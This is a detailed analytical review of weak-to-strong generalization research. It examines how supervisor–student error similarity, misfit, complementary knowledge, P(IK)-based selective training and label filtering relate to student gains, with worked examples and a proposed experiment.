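### The supervisors that dropped out

Goel and colleagues also trained students with three other supervisors: SmolLM 1.7B from Hugging Face, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. On some tasks these supervisors were less accurate than the initial student, and the student got worse. The researchers excluded all three models from the analysis, even on tasks where the supervisors may have worked normally.

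Excluding useless supervisors selects runs by their outcome, which similarity is supposed to predict. The exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to study successful weak-to-strong training, but it may affect the correlations. A supervisor that is clearly worse than the student tends to have low similarity to it. The missing runs may well have combined low similarity with a loss, the opposite of the reported trend, so including them could have weakened the −0.85. The effect on the −0.35 is harder to guess, since that figure already accounts for the accuracy gap.

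The exclusion also limits how a developer could use the finding. Similarity predicted gains among supervisors already known to be good enough, and a developer needs true labels to identify those supervisors. The researchers also dropped the HellaSwag task, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. Both supervisors and students often scored below 60% on it, where guessing gives 50%. This omission is less worrying because a near-random supervisor has little knowledge to pass on.

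The paper is inconsistent about which Llama model it used as a supervisor. Its list of supervisors includes Llama 3.2 1B, but the results tables for each pair show Llama 3.2 3B instead. The 3B model is probably correct, because the paper also lists 1B among the discarded models. The error affects three of the 12 pairs. It doesn't change the argument, but anyone repeating the experiment from the list of models would start with the wrong supervisor.

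Goel and colleagues claim only that dissimilarity correlates with larger gains. They write that showing causation would require a way to make one model less similar to another without making it less capable, which they call a challenging open problem.

### Disagreement before and after training

An older finding, easily confused with this one, also links gains to disagreement. Burns and colleagues observed that students which ended up disagreeing more with their supervisors also outperformed them by more. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave this a mathematical basis for tasks where the answer is a number, under certain assumptions about the student. They call the disagreement that remains after training the misfit. In their experiments on synthetic data and on predicting the properties of molecules, the student's gain over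 its supervisor was almost equal to the misfit.

Misfit is only available once the student has finished training, so it can't be used to forecast whether the training is worth doing. Charikar and colleagues used it to choose among students that they had already trained. They subtracted the misfit from the supervisor's error and picked the student with the smallest result. They tested this rule with eight small supervisors on a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat. It picked the student with the lowest true error, 1.07, although the estimated error was 0.90. The student it ranked third was actually second best. The rule also requires true labels to measure the supervisor's error.

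The two findings concern different gains as well as different times. Misfit tracks the gain over the supervisor, while Goel and colleagues predicted student gain. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have no misfit and no gain over the supervisor, but its student gain would equal the whole accuracy gap. So a student can start out very unlike its supervisor, learn a lot from it, and finish with little misfit.

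Forecasting gains from similarity also requires true labels. Measuring how often two models agree doesn't require knowing the right answers, but CAPA's correction for chance does, and Goel and colleagues used labelled validation questions for this. Such a set might not exist in the situation that weak-to-strong training is meant to imitate, where nobody can reliably label the questions.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that unlabelled data cannot always determine the best way to combine supervisors, in a simplified setting where students learn by a linear rule and scores are based on squared error. In one of their examples, two possible worlds have the same questions, the same supervisors' answers and the same trained students, but different true answers. The best combination of two supervisors gives one of them 5/8 of the weight in one world and 3/8 in the other, and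 no amount of unlabelled data could tell a developer which world is the real one. A fairly small number of true labels can settle the choice. The number needed depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student.

### Evidence since 2025

Li and Cai cite the result of Goel and colleagues as a sign that accuracy is not all that matters in a supervisor, and Li and Cai's theory supports the general idea. In their setting, a supervisor's errors harm the student only if the student can reproduce them. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 when the supervisor's largest errors are of a kind the student can't represent, and 6 when the student learns them. In simulated groups of supervisors, the correlation between the ranking by accuracy and the ranking by usefulness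 to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did.

This is a useful warning against choosing supervisors on accuracy alone, but it isn't a replication. The experiments all use artificial data and leave open whether real supervisors' errors are structured in a way that makes accuracy an unreliable guide to usefulness. Their criterion also differs from error overlap, because it depends on which errors the student would learn, whereas CAPA counts which errors the student already makes.

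*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) comes closer to the claim in its mathematics. It covers training data with misleading patterns that hold for most examples but fail for a minority group. In its model, the student's gain over the supervisor rises as the two become less similar. Similarity here refers to the internal features that the models use, and it may not match the overlap in their mistakes. The direction agrees with the experimental result, but the gain is different.

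Reward modelling would be a demanding place to repeat the experiment, since the original 2023 gains there were small. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students as reward models using three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. They tested each student on the dataset that supplied its training questions and on others of the same kind. They paired a 1-billion-parameter Llama with an 8-billion one, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen with an 8-billion one.

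Gains on the original dataset often failed to carry over to others. A Qwen student trained on harmlessness preferences beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on the same kind of data but by only 0.52 on another harmlessness dataset. In another case, the confidence-based loss gave a PGR of 1,537.5% on the training dataset, which is possible only when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor, but on one of the other datasets the student did slightly worse than its supervisor.

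Le and colleagues gave each student one supervisor from its own family. Their comparison doesn't involve supervisor–student similarity, so it doesn't test the similarity claim, but it shows what a good test on preferences would have to include. Goel and colleagues measured similarity and gain on questions from the same dataset, and the supervisor that looks best there might not produce the student that does best on other data.

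The training method can also make a large difference for a fixed pair of models. Le and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the student's internal activations close to those of the pretrained model. In one comparison, this raised the gain over the supervisor on an unseen dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The similarity between the supervisor and the initial student is the same whichever method follows, so at most it can predict gains for a given way of training.

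A test on generated text, such as essays or computer programs, would be harder still, because CAPA has no version for it.

### An experiment that would settle it

The most direct test would keep the task and student fixed and use many equally accurate supervisors whose mistakes overlap with the student's to different degrees. If the student were 70% accurate and every supervisor 80% accurate, the share of questions that both get wrong could range from 6%, if their errors are unrelated, to 20%, if the student misses every question the supervisor misses. Error consistency would then range from 0 to 0.74.

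This design removes most of the problems above. The accuracy gap is constant, so there is no need to estimate its effect and subtract it. The initial student is the same model in every run, so it can't make some runs look both dissimilar and promising. Student gain, gain over the supervisor and PGR must also rank the supervisors in the same order, because the starting accuracy, the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling are all constant.

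Researchers could obtain equally accurate supervisors that make different mistakes in two ways. They could fine-tune small models from many developers, adjusting the number of true labels until each model reaches 80% accuracy. These supervisors would make natural mistakes but would also differ in other ways, such as confidence. Alternatively, researchers could flip 20% of the true labels, choosing how many of the flipped questions are ones the student gets wrong. Burns and colleagues built sets of equally accurate labels in a similar way. Flipping labels gives full control over how much the supervisor's errors overlap with the student's, and any difference in the students' accuracy would come from where the errors fall. But students may find artificial errors easier to ignore than a real model's, so the experiment should include both versions.

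Either version would have to be fairly large. Measuring each supervisor's accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 6,000 questions. If the true correlation within a task were −0.35, detecting it four times out of five would take about 60 supervisors, and Goel and colleagues had four. Spreading the supervisors over several tasks would help, as long as the analysis compared them only within each task. Each supervisor would also need repeated runs. Goel and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a different random half of the training data changed about 10% of its predictions, so with only one run per supervisor, researchers could mistake that noise for an effect of similarity.

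If students ended up equally accurate whichever supervisor they had, error overlap would not help developers choose between equally accurate supervisors, and the correlation across tasks would come from differences between the tasks. A steady rise in student accuracy as overlap fell would show that the supervisor's particular mistakes matter, and developers could use the slope to work out how many points of supervisor accuracy a given drop in overlap is worth.

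## What does a weaker supervisor know that its student does not, and how much of it is passed on?

A dissimilar supervisor can add to what a student could learn alone only if it is right where the student would stay wrong. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, there were few such cases: on only about 3% of test questions was the supervisor right and the strong model still wrong after training on true labels. Students trained by the supervisors answered 42% of these questions correctly. This probably overstates how much the supervisors passed on, because retraining a strong model on different examples corrects some of its errors without a supervisor.

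### What weaker image classifiers get right

Image recognition provided earlier evidence that weak models can be right where stronger ones are wrong. In *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them*, Roth, Thede and colleagues (2023) drew 466 random pairs from a public library of models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They made one model in each pair the teacher and the other the student, and counted the images that only the teacher classified correctly. The students had already been fully trained on true labels, so these images count as complementary knowledge.

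Teachers that were more accurate than their students were right on many images that the students got wrong. As teachers got worse, the share of these images fell, then levelled off at about 2%, even for teachers up to 20 percentage points less accurate than their students. The share was only about 0.03% for networks with random settings, so lucky guessing doesn't explain the 2%.

The teacher is right and the student wrong on 2% of images, which is much less than two unrelated models would produce. If a student is 80% accurate and an unrelated teacher is 60% accurate, this should happen on 12% of images. At 2%, the teacher is right on only a tenth of the images the student gets wrong.

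Much of a weaker teacher's extra knowledge was also concentrated in a small number of classes, which tended to be related in meaning. A classifier that is worse overall can therefore be better at one group of similar objects, which Roth and colleagues call a "relative area of expertise".

### Why ordinary distillation lost more than it gained

Roth and colleagues first tried to pass this knowledge on with standard knowledge distillation, which trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each class. They paired 20 students with 20 teachers, and the student ended up more accurate than before in 32.5% of the transfers.

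Distillation made the student copy the teacher on every image, including those it already classified correctly. In the example above, the teacher alone is right on 2% of images and the student alone on 22%, so a student that copied the teacher perfectly would gain 2 percentage points and lose 22. In practice, most students copied the teacher only partly, but they still tended to forget more than they learned.

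To solve this, they split the training images between two teachers, the other model and a frozen copy of the original student. For each image, they trained the student to match whichever teacher gave the correct class a higher probability. The success rate rose to 92.5%, compared with only 80% when they limited how far the student's parameters could move instead of splitting the images.

This split requires the true label of every image. Roth and colleagues also tested a version without labels, which follows whichever model is more confident. It assigned the teacher 72% of the images that only the teacher got right and 9% of those that only the student got right. Across eight students trained on all of ImageNet, average gains ranged from 0.17 to 0.96 points without labels and from 0.15 to 0.65 points with them. The 92.5% comes from the version with labels, on a tenth of the data.

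These gains are small and fall well short of the complementary knowledge available. One student that was already 84.6% accurate improved by 0.26 points with a teacher 4.8 points less accurate. But students usually learned the classes where their teacher's advantage was greatest, and larger students took up more of this knowledge than smaller ones.

This kind of transfer is easier in image classification for two reasons. Training and testing use the same 1,000 classes, so a student that learns to tell two breeds of dog apart can use that on new photographs. The students had also already learned the task, so their confidence is a reasonable guide to whether they are right. In weak-to-strong training, the initial student has barely learned the task, and test questions may depend on facts that never came up in training.

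### Four groups of test questions

To separate knowledge the student already had from knowledge it took from its supervisor, Goel and colleagues trained the supervisor and the strong ceiling on the same half of the data, with true labels. The supervisor therefore had no true labels that the ceiling lacked, and neither model had seen the questions the student would train on. The researchers sorted the test questions by which of these two models got them right and measured the trained student's accuracy on each group.

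The group sizes in the table below follow from the average accuracies that Goel and colleagues report. The student's accuracies are averages over all tasks and model pairs.

| Which model is right | Share of test questions | Trained student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and ceiling | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| Only the ceiling | 10.0% | 71.9% |
| Only the supervisor | 2.9% | 42.2% |
| Neither | 10.8% | 12.2% |

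On questions where only the ceiling model is right, the student cannot have got the correct answer from its supervisor, so Goel and colleagues count the 71.9% there as elicitation. Where only the supervisor is right, they attribute the 42.2% to complementary knowledge. They conclude that both contribute to the student's gains.

Elicitation contributes far more to overall accuracy because it can help on more questions. Multiplying each group's size by the students' accuracy on it gives about 7.2 points for questions that only the ceiling gets right and 1.2 points for those that only the supervisor gets right. These figures are approximate, since the same calculation across all four groups totals 83.9%, while the students' reported average is 82.5%. The difference probably arises because group sizes vary between tasks.

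The ceiling was the same strong model as the student, but trained on true labels instead of the supervisor's. Every question had two options, so when the supervisor and the ceiling disagreed, the student's answer matched one of them. It matched the ceiling 71.9% of the time when the ceiling was right and 57.8% of the time when the ceiling was wrong.

### How much of the 42% is noise?

Students were right on 12.2% of questions that neither the supervisor nor the ceiling answered correctly. Goel and colleagues attribute this mostly to chance, since retraining a model on true labels from the other half of the data changed 10–11% of its predictions. Each question has only two options, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right. If 12% is the noise floor, the students' 42.2% is about 30 points above it.

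But a single noise floor is too simple, because predictions change more often on some questions than on others. The student disagreed with the other two models on only 2.8% of the questions that both of those models got right. Changes must be much more common on other questions, probably including those a model gets wrong.

A rough calculation suggests how often retraining would correct the ceiling's errors. If retraining the ceiling on the other half of the data changes 10% of its predictions and leaves its accuracy the same, half of those changes, or 5% of all questions, must go from wrong to right. The ceiling is wrong on 13.7% of questions, so retraining would correct about 36% of its errors. The 10–11% figure covers both weak and strong models, and the strong models may be more stable. If only 6% of their predictions changed, retraining would correct about 22% of their errors.

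Questions that the supervisor gets right are easier, on average, than questions that both models get wrong, so any third model would probably do better on them, whether or not it had learned from the supervisor. The difference between 42.2% and 12.2% therefore reflects both the supervisor's influence and the difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions.

A better baseline would be the strong model retrained on true labels for the student's half of the data and scored on the questions that only the supervisor got right. If it answered 42% of them correctly, the supervisor's labels would have added nothing that true labels don't provide. If it answered 25% correctly, the remaining 17 points would be a fair estimate of what the supervisor passed on. Goel and colleagues retrained models this way to measure how many predictions change, but they report only the overall rate of change.

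### Memorising and generalising

Students' answers to the training questions show that they did learn from their supervisors' labels. Goel and colleagues repeated the split on the half of the data that the student had trained on. The student was right on 59% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling got wrong, and on 56% of those that the ceiling got right and the supervisor got wrong.

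The pattern is easier to see as the share of questions on which the student gave the supervisor's answer:

| Which model is right | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the supervisor | 59% | 42% |
| Only the ceiling | 44% | 28% |

Students gave the supervisor's answer more often on questions they had trained on than on new ones, by 17 points when the answer was right and about 16 points when it was wrong. This increase looks like memorisation of individual labels, since it was almost the same for right and wrong answers. On new questions, students gave the supervisor's answer 14 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. That part of the learning generalised, although some of the difference may again come from how hard the questions were.

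Memorisation would explain why little of a supervisor's unusual knowledge reaches the test questions. Suppose the supervisor knows the boiling point of a certain liquid and the student does not. A label on a question about that liquid can teach the student the fact, but it won't help with a test question about a different liquid. A rule for telling whether a sentence is grammatical, by contrast, applies to every new sentence. Goel and colleagues' tasks include both kinds of knowledge, and the averages don't show which kind students learned from their supervisors.

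Training the student for longer would not be a good way to pass on more of what the supervisor knows. The ceiling alone gets more than three times as many questions right as the supervisor alone does. If students gave the supervisor's answer 16 points more often in both groups of test questions, they would gain about 0.5 points of accuracy on the questions only the supervisor gets right and lose 1.6 on those only the ceiling gets right.

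### A higher ceiling

Complementary knowledge could in principle take a student past the strong ceiling, so Goel and colleagues propose a higher ceiling, the share of questions that the supervisor or the strong-ceiling model answers correctly. This ceiling is 14.1 points above the initial student's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Above the initial student |
|---|---|---|
| Initial student | 75.1% | |
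| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | +4.1 |
| Trained student | 82.5% | +7.4 |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% | +11.2 |
| Combined ceiling | 89.2% | +14.1 |

This order held on all 15 tasks when averaged over the pairs of models. Replacing the strong ceiling with the combined one lowers PGR on these averages from about 46% to 33% (3.3 ÷ 10.0), even though the students are the same.

The combined ceiling is the accuracy someone would reach by consulting both models and always knowing which to believe. Part of its lead over the strong ceiling is luck, because any two imperfect models will between them be right more often than either alone. Pairing the strong ceiling model with a retrained copy of itself would give about 91% if 10% of its predictions changed, and about 89% if 6% did. The second figure is as high as the combined ceiling, without a weak supervisor. So the 2.9 points between the strong and combined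 ceilings are weak evidence that the supervisors knew things their students did not.

### Can a student reach it?

To beat the strong ceiling, a student has to take the supervisor's answer where only the supervisor is right without taking it too often elsewhere. Suppose that it otherwise answers like the ceiling, but gives the supervisor's answer on a share a of the questions that only the supervisor gets right, and a share b of those that only the ceiling gets right:

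gain over the strong ceiling = 2.9 × a − 10.0 × b

The student comes out ahead only if a is more than about 3.4 times b. Goel and colleagues' students had a = 0.42 and b = 0.28, a ratio of 1.5. The confidence rule that Roth and colleagues used on images had a = 0.72 and b = 0.09, a ratio of 8. An equally good rule on these language tasks would take a student about 1.2 points above the strong ceiling, less than half the way to the combined ceiling.

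However, choosing the right training labels isn't enough for the student to beat the strong ceiling. Even a perfect method would give it correct labels only on the training questions that at least one of the two models can answer, while the ceiling was trained on correct labels for all of its questions. The student can't consult the supervisor at test time, so it has to learn something from the supervisor in training that the same number of true labels would not have taught it.

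There are at least three ways this could happen. First, the supervisor's probabilities can carry more information than a plain right or wrong. Roth and colleagues' student models improved in this way on images whose true labels they had already trained on. Second, weak labels may be far more plentiful than true ones, although Goel and colleagues used about 5,000 of each. Third, the supervisor may help select better examples to train on.

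Li and Cai show that the student's own training rule also matters. In their mathematical setting, a student with unlimited data that finds the closest match to its labels it can represent has the error it would have with true labels, plus whatever part of the supervisor's errors it can learn. Weak labels therefore can't make it more accurate than true labels would. A student whose training doesn't reach the closest match, for example because it stops early, can do better with weak labels than with true ones, because the supervisor's errors may partly cancel the student's own bias. Real fine-tuning is more like this second case, but the result shows only that such an improvement is possible, not that it is likely.

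They also show that, in a simplified statistical setting, combining weak supervisors with a few true labels can beat every method that uses those true labels alone. This requires that true labels are scarce relative to the complexity of the task and that the best mixture of supervisors captures most of the answer. For a developer with some true labels, beating those methods is a more realistic target than reaching the combined ceiling.

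### Using weak labels only where the student needs them

Selective weak-to-strong training lets the student keep its own answer when it probably knows it. Lang and colleagues built this around an estimate called P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which the strong model produces for each question. The method has three steps:

1. The strong model answers questions from a different dataset that has true labels. The researchers mark each answer right or wrong and train the model to predict which it will be.
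2. For each question in the new task, the model estimates P(IK). If this is above 0.8, the model's own answer becomes the training label.
3. Otherwise, the label comes from the supervisor, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The supervisor's label has 90% of the weight and the similar questions have 10%.

In the main experiments, the other dataset was ARC, a set of school science questions. P(IK) was 99.6% for a question whose answer is "cancer" and 13.4% for one that offered "acid snow" as the product of pollutants dissolving in rain.

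The table shows accuracy for a 14-billion-parameter student with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA tests common-sense understanding of short stories.

| Model or training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 83.8% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Student, weak labels only | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Student, with auxiliary confidence loss | 89.5% | 82.5% | 81.3% |
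| Student, with P(IK) training but no selection | 90.0% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Student, full selective method | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

Selective training beat plain training on weak labels by about 2.5 points on all three tasks. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, it gained 5.4 points on SciQ, 2.8 on BoolQ and 3.1 on CosmosQA.

Much of the improvement came from training the student to predict P(IK) on ARC, rather than from selecting labels. This training raised its accuracy by 1.9 points on SciQ and 1.7 on BoolQ, even when the estimates weren't used to choose labels. It uses true labels, which plain weak-to-strong training doesn't have. The full method added another 0.6 points on SciQ and 0.8 on BoolQ. On CosmosQA, P(IK) training added 0.9 points and the full method another 1.6. A competing method that only changed the loss function also reached 83.3% on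 BoolQ. Lang and colleagues give no margins of error.

P(IK) measures only what the student knows. When it is low, the student trains on the supervisor's label even if the supervisor is also likely to be wrong. When the student is confident but mistaken, the method discards the supervisor's label even if that label is correct. All the students also stayed well below the strong ceiling, so the experiments give no evidence that a student can reach the combined ceiling.

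The estimates were also least reliable on the hardest tasks. Lang and colleagues measured how often P(IK) was higher for a question the model got right than for one it got wrong, where guessing would give 50%. After training on ARC, the score was 89% on SciQ and 79% on BoolQ, but 64% on a harder test of common sense and 48% on school mathematics problems. Training P(IK) on the same kind of question raised the mathematics score only to 69%.

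### Filtering the supervisor's labels

The alternative is to estimate whether the supervisor is right. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict this from the supervisor's internal activations. The network learned from a labelled dataset and then scored the supervisor's answers on a new one. The student trained only on the highest-scoring answers.

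On five multiple-choice tests, the filter helped most where unfiltered weak labels had helped little. With a 1-billion-parameter supervisor that was 43.1% accurate, a 13-billion-parameter student started at 73.8%. Randomly chosen weak labels raised it to 74.7% and filtered ones to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with the same number of true labels. A 14-billion-parameter student from another family reached 87.1% with filtered labels and 87.0% with true ones. Filtered labels therefore roughly matched the strong ceiling but hardly exceeded it.

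In chess, a 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% of test puzzles after training on filtered labels from a supervisor that solved only 6.9%. The same student solved 39.9% after training on an equal number of true labels. Most of this 4.2-point advantage came from which puzzles the filter selected. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept those puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the student still solved 43.6%, so the supervisor's own moves added only about half a point.

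Those moves differed from the official solution on fewer than 5% of the selected puzzles. The researchers checked the differing moves with Stockfish, a strong chess program, and found that many were at least as good as the official ones. Some of the supervisor's apparent errors were therefore errors in the ground-truth labels, which would make the supervisor look less knowledgeable than it was in a four-part split like the one above.

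The filter also favoured easier puzzles. Training on random puzzles of the same difficulty helped the smaller students, but a 14-billion-parameter student solved only 35.9% after this training, compared with 38.1% after training on an unfiltered random selection. Easiness alone therefore doesn't explain the larger students' gains. Favouring easy puzzles still makes the filter a poor tool for finding complementary knowledge, because a strong student is likely to solve them anyway.

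Like P(IK), the filter needs true labels from a related task. It worked on new datasets with the same kind of question but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. On competition mathematics problems, 69% of the labels it kept were correct, compared with 98% on the multiple-choice tests.

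## Why would a student correct some of its supervisor's errors and copy others?

A student tends to copy the errors it can express as a rule in its own features and average out the others. That would explain why two equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students, and it suggests when a supervisor unlike its student should help or do harm. Most of the evidence comes from proofs about simple models in which the student fits one layer on top of fixed features. Experiments test how far these proofs carry over to real networks.

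### Learners that teach each other

The idea that two learners can teach each other when their errors differ is much older than weak-to-strong training. In co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced in 1998, each learner uses a different part of every example. To recognise the home pages of university courses, one learner uses the words on a page and the other uses the words in links to it. Both start with a few correctly labelled pages, and each then labels more pages for the other.

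Suppose the link reader labels 80% of pages correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the words on the pages. Among pages that contain the word "syllabus", about 80% of its labels are still right, so the page reader learns that "syllabus" indicates a course page. The wrong labels act as random noise because no word predicts them. But if the link reader's mistakes fell mostly on pages that mention laboratories, the page reader would learn that pattern.

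Later analyses loosened the requirement for separate parts. Wei Wang and Zhi-Hua Zhou (2017), for example, studied versions in which both learners see the same data and differ only in their methods. The learners can still help each other if they differ enough. Weak-to-strong training is a one-way version of this arrangement, in which the student never labels anything for its supervisor. Charikar and colleagues describe this older work on disagreement between classifiers as closely related to their result about misfit, which is the disagreement that remains between a student and its supervisor after training.

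### Misfit as one side of a triangle

Their theorem concerns tasks where the answer is a number and a model's error is its average squared distance from the true answer. In its simple geometric proof, each model is a point whose coordinates are its answers to all the questions. The supervisor's error is the squared distance between the supervisor and the truth, and the misfit is the squared distance between the supervisor and the trained student.

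The student can't reach every point, because its features limit which answers it can give. Picture the points it can reach as a flat sheet of paper, with the truth somewhere on the sheet and the supervisor floating above it. Training on the supervisor's labels moves the student to the point on the sheet closest to the supervisor, which is directly below it. The line from the student up to the supervisor and the line from the student across to the truth therefore meet at a right angle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives:

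supervisor's error = misfit + student's error

The student's gain over the supervisor is therefore exactly equal to the misfit.

The algebra shows what the proof relies on. For one question, let w be the supervisor's answer, s the student's and t the true answer. Since w − t = (w − s) + (s − t), squaring and averaging over questions gives:

average of (w − t)² = average of (w − s)² + average of (s − t)² + 2 × average of (w − s)(s − t)

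If the last term were negative, a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor, and the student would already have taken that step in training. So the term is zero or positive. On a flat sheet it must be zero, because if it were positive, a small step away from the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor.

If the student's range has a limit, the last term can be positive and the gain can exceed the misfit. Suppose the true answer to a question is 0, the supervisor answers 3 and the student can't give any answer above 1. The student answers 1, the closest it can get to 3. The misfit is 4, but the error falls from 9 to 1, a gain of 8.

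The proof requires four conditions:

- Answers are numbers, and squared error measures how good they are.
- The student's range is convex, meaning that any mixture of two rules it could learn is also a rule it could learn. This holds when training changes only a final linear layer.
- Training finds the closest match to the supervisor, as it would with unlimited examples.
- The student's features can express the true answers exactly.

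None of the four conditions concerns the supervisor. If they hold, the student does at least as well as the supervisor, whether the labels come from a small model, a person or a random number generator. When a real student does worse, at least one condition must have failed.

Charikar and colleagues themselves relaxed the last two assumptions. If the student's lowest achievable error is ε, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to √ε. It also weakens by an amount that shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving that amount takes 16 times as many examples. These corrections can be large. On a dataset about how well molecules dissolve in water, one supervisor's error minus the misfit was −0.89, although an error can't be negative, and the student's true error was 1.39.

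*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves a similar guarantee with squared error replaced by a loss based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Convexity may also matter less than the proof suggests. When Charikar and colleagues broke that condition by adding a nonlinear step after the student's last layer, the gain still matched the misfit for all three functions they tried.

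The condition that the student can express the truth matters most, because without it, misfit with the supervisor can make the student less accurate. In one experiment on synthetic data, an 8-layer network normally learned from a 2-layer one. With the roles reversed, the 2-layer student was less accurate than its supervisor by roughly the size of the misfit. The same happened with the original roles when the networks had little pretraining data, because the smaller network then learned better features than the larger one. A large misfit can mean that the student dropped its supervisor's errors or that it failed to learn its supervisor's correct answers.

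On yes-or-no questions, a student that disagrees with its supervisor either corrects an error or makes a new one. The student's gain over the supervisor is the share of questions it corrects minus the share it newly gets wrong, and the misfit is the sum of the two. The averages from Goel and colleagues' four groups of test questions imply that students disagreed with their supervisors on about 12% of questions, correcting about 8.5% and getting about 3.8% newly wrong. On those tasks, the gain was less than half the misfit.

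### Equal errors, different students

In the numerical setting, supervisors with the same error can produce either a perfect student or one that gains nothing. Suppose the price of a house depends only on its size. Let x be the size relative to the average, scaled so that x² averages 1, and let the true price, also relative to the average, be 3x. Let z be the colour of the front door on the same scale, unrelated to size. The student's features include size but not door colour, so it can learn any multiple of x but nothing that involves z.

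| Supervisor | Its answer | Its error | Trained student's answer | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5x | 4 | 5x | 0 | 4 |
| G | 3x + 2z | 4 | 3x | 4 | 0 |
| H | 4x + 1.73z | 4 | 4x | 3 | 1 |

Supervisor F exaggerates the effect of size. The student can represent that mistake, so it copies the mistake completely. Supervisor G gets the effect of size right but also counts the door colour. If the student answers ax, its average squared distance from G's labels is (3 − a)² + 4, which is smallest when a is 3. No choice of a changes the 4, so the student ends up with the true rule. Supervisor H makes some of each mistake, and the student copies only the part that concerns size. In each row, the misfit and the student's error add up to the supervisor's error of 4.

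Comparing errors before training could lead us to choose the wrong supervisor here. Suppose the initial student gives every house the average price, so its answer is always 0 and its error is −3x. F's error is +2x, which always has the opposite sign, while G's error of 2z is unrelated to the student's. F therefore looks least like the student, yet the student copies all of F's errors and none of G's. The example is extreme because the initial student has learned nothing about what affects prices, but it shows that the errors a student already makes can be a poor guide to the errors it would learn.

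### When the supervisor's errors are noise

*Discrepancies are Virtue* analyses the case where both models have features good enough for the task and the supervisor's errors come mainly from noise in its training labels. If a person mislabelled some of the training examples, the supervisor partly fits those mistakes, and it would have made different errors if trained on different examples. The part of a model's error that depends on which examples and labels it happened to be trained on is its variance.

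In this analysis, a model's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions among its features that matter for fine-tuning. For example, a car's brand can be recognisable from its logo, which takes few features to describe, or from its overall design, which takes many. If the supervisor uses the design and the student uses the logo, errors that depend on details of the design look random relative to the student's features. The two learners in co-training are in the same situation.

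Let d_w and d_s be the number of directions that the supervisor and the student use, and let "shared" be the overlap between them. A direction that both models use counts as 1, a direction that is unrelated to anything in the other model counts as 0, and a partly aligned direction counts as something in between. The supervisor trains on n true labels with noise of variance σ², and the student trains on N weak labels. Assuming the supervisor's features follow a bell curve, the student's variance is:

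student's variance = σ² ÷ (n − d_w − 1) × [shared + (d_s ÷ N) × (d_w − shared)]

The student copies all of the supervisor's noise in the directions they share. More weak labels don't help there, because every label from the same supervisor contains the same mistake. In the supervisor's other directions, the student averages the noise over N labels, so only the fraction d_s ÷ N remains.

In the paper's artificial regression task, the student uses 100 directions, the supervisor uses 200, and σ² is 0.01. Suppose the supervisor has 601 true labels and the student has 5,000 weak ones. The paper gives the supervisor's own variance as σ² × d_w ÷ n, which is 0.0033 here. The table applies the formulas to two levels of overlap, with all variances in thousandths.

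| | 10 shared directions | 90 shared directions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 0.35 | 2.3 |
| Same strong model trained on the 601 true labels | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With 10 shared directions, the bracket in the formula is 10 + 0.02 × 190 = 13.8, and with 90 it is 90 + 0.02 × 110 = 92.2. Both students beat the supervisor, but only the student with 10 shared directions also beats the strong model trained directly on the supervisor's true labels. Unlimited weak labels would lower the figure for the student with 90 shared directions only from 2.3 to 2.25. The paper's simulations showed the same pattern and closely matched the formulas.

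This tests the noise formula under conditions that suit it. By the published recipe, the true answers in this task vary so little that always giving the average answer would produce an error of about 0.3 thousandths, compared with 0.35 thousandths for the best student. A supervisor that misses part of the truth therefore adds almost no error. In the paper, when the noise was reduced to about the size of the error caused by the models' inability to express the true answers, the student could fail to beat its supervisor.

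### How well real models fit the noise account

*Discrepancies are Virtue* also tested the idea on real images and text. In one experiment, five ResNets (a common family of image classifiers) supervised a stronger image model, CLIP, in estimating people's ages from photos of their faces. PGR tended to be higher when the shared directions made up a smaller part of the supervisor's features.

However, the measure of sharing is doubtful. The student represents each photograph with 768 numbers and the supervisors use 512 or 2,048, with no known correspondence between one model's numbers and the other's. The researchers matched them through a random rotation, which should destroy any real alignment. The overlaps they report almost exactly equal the product of the two intrinsic dimensions divided by the smaller number of features. For ResNet50, this gives 443 × 522 ÷ 768 = 301.1, and the reported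 overlap is 301.06. For ResNet18, it gives 443 × 194 ÷ 512 = 167.9, and the reported overlap is 167.64.

The reported overlaps therefore follow from the sizes of the feature sets and are almost no evidence of whether the two models use the same features. The ratio of overlap to supervisor dimension takes only two values, about 87% for the two smallest ResNets and about 58% for the three larger ones. The experiment shows that larger ResNets tended to give higher PGR, which could have several causes. A test on coloured digits has a similar problem, since dividing by the larger number of features gives 6.4 and 1.65 for two supervisors whose reported overlaps are 6.23 and 1.74.

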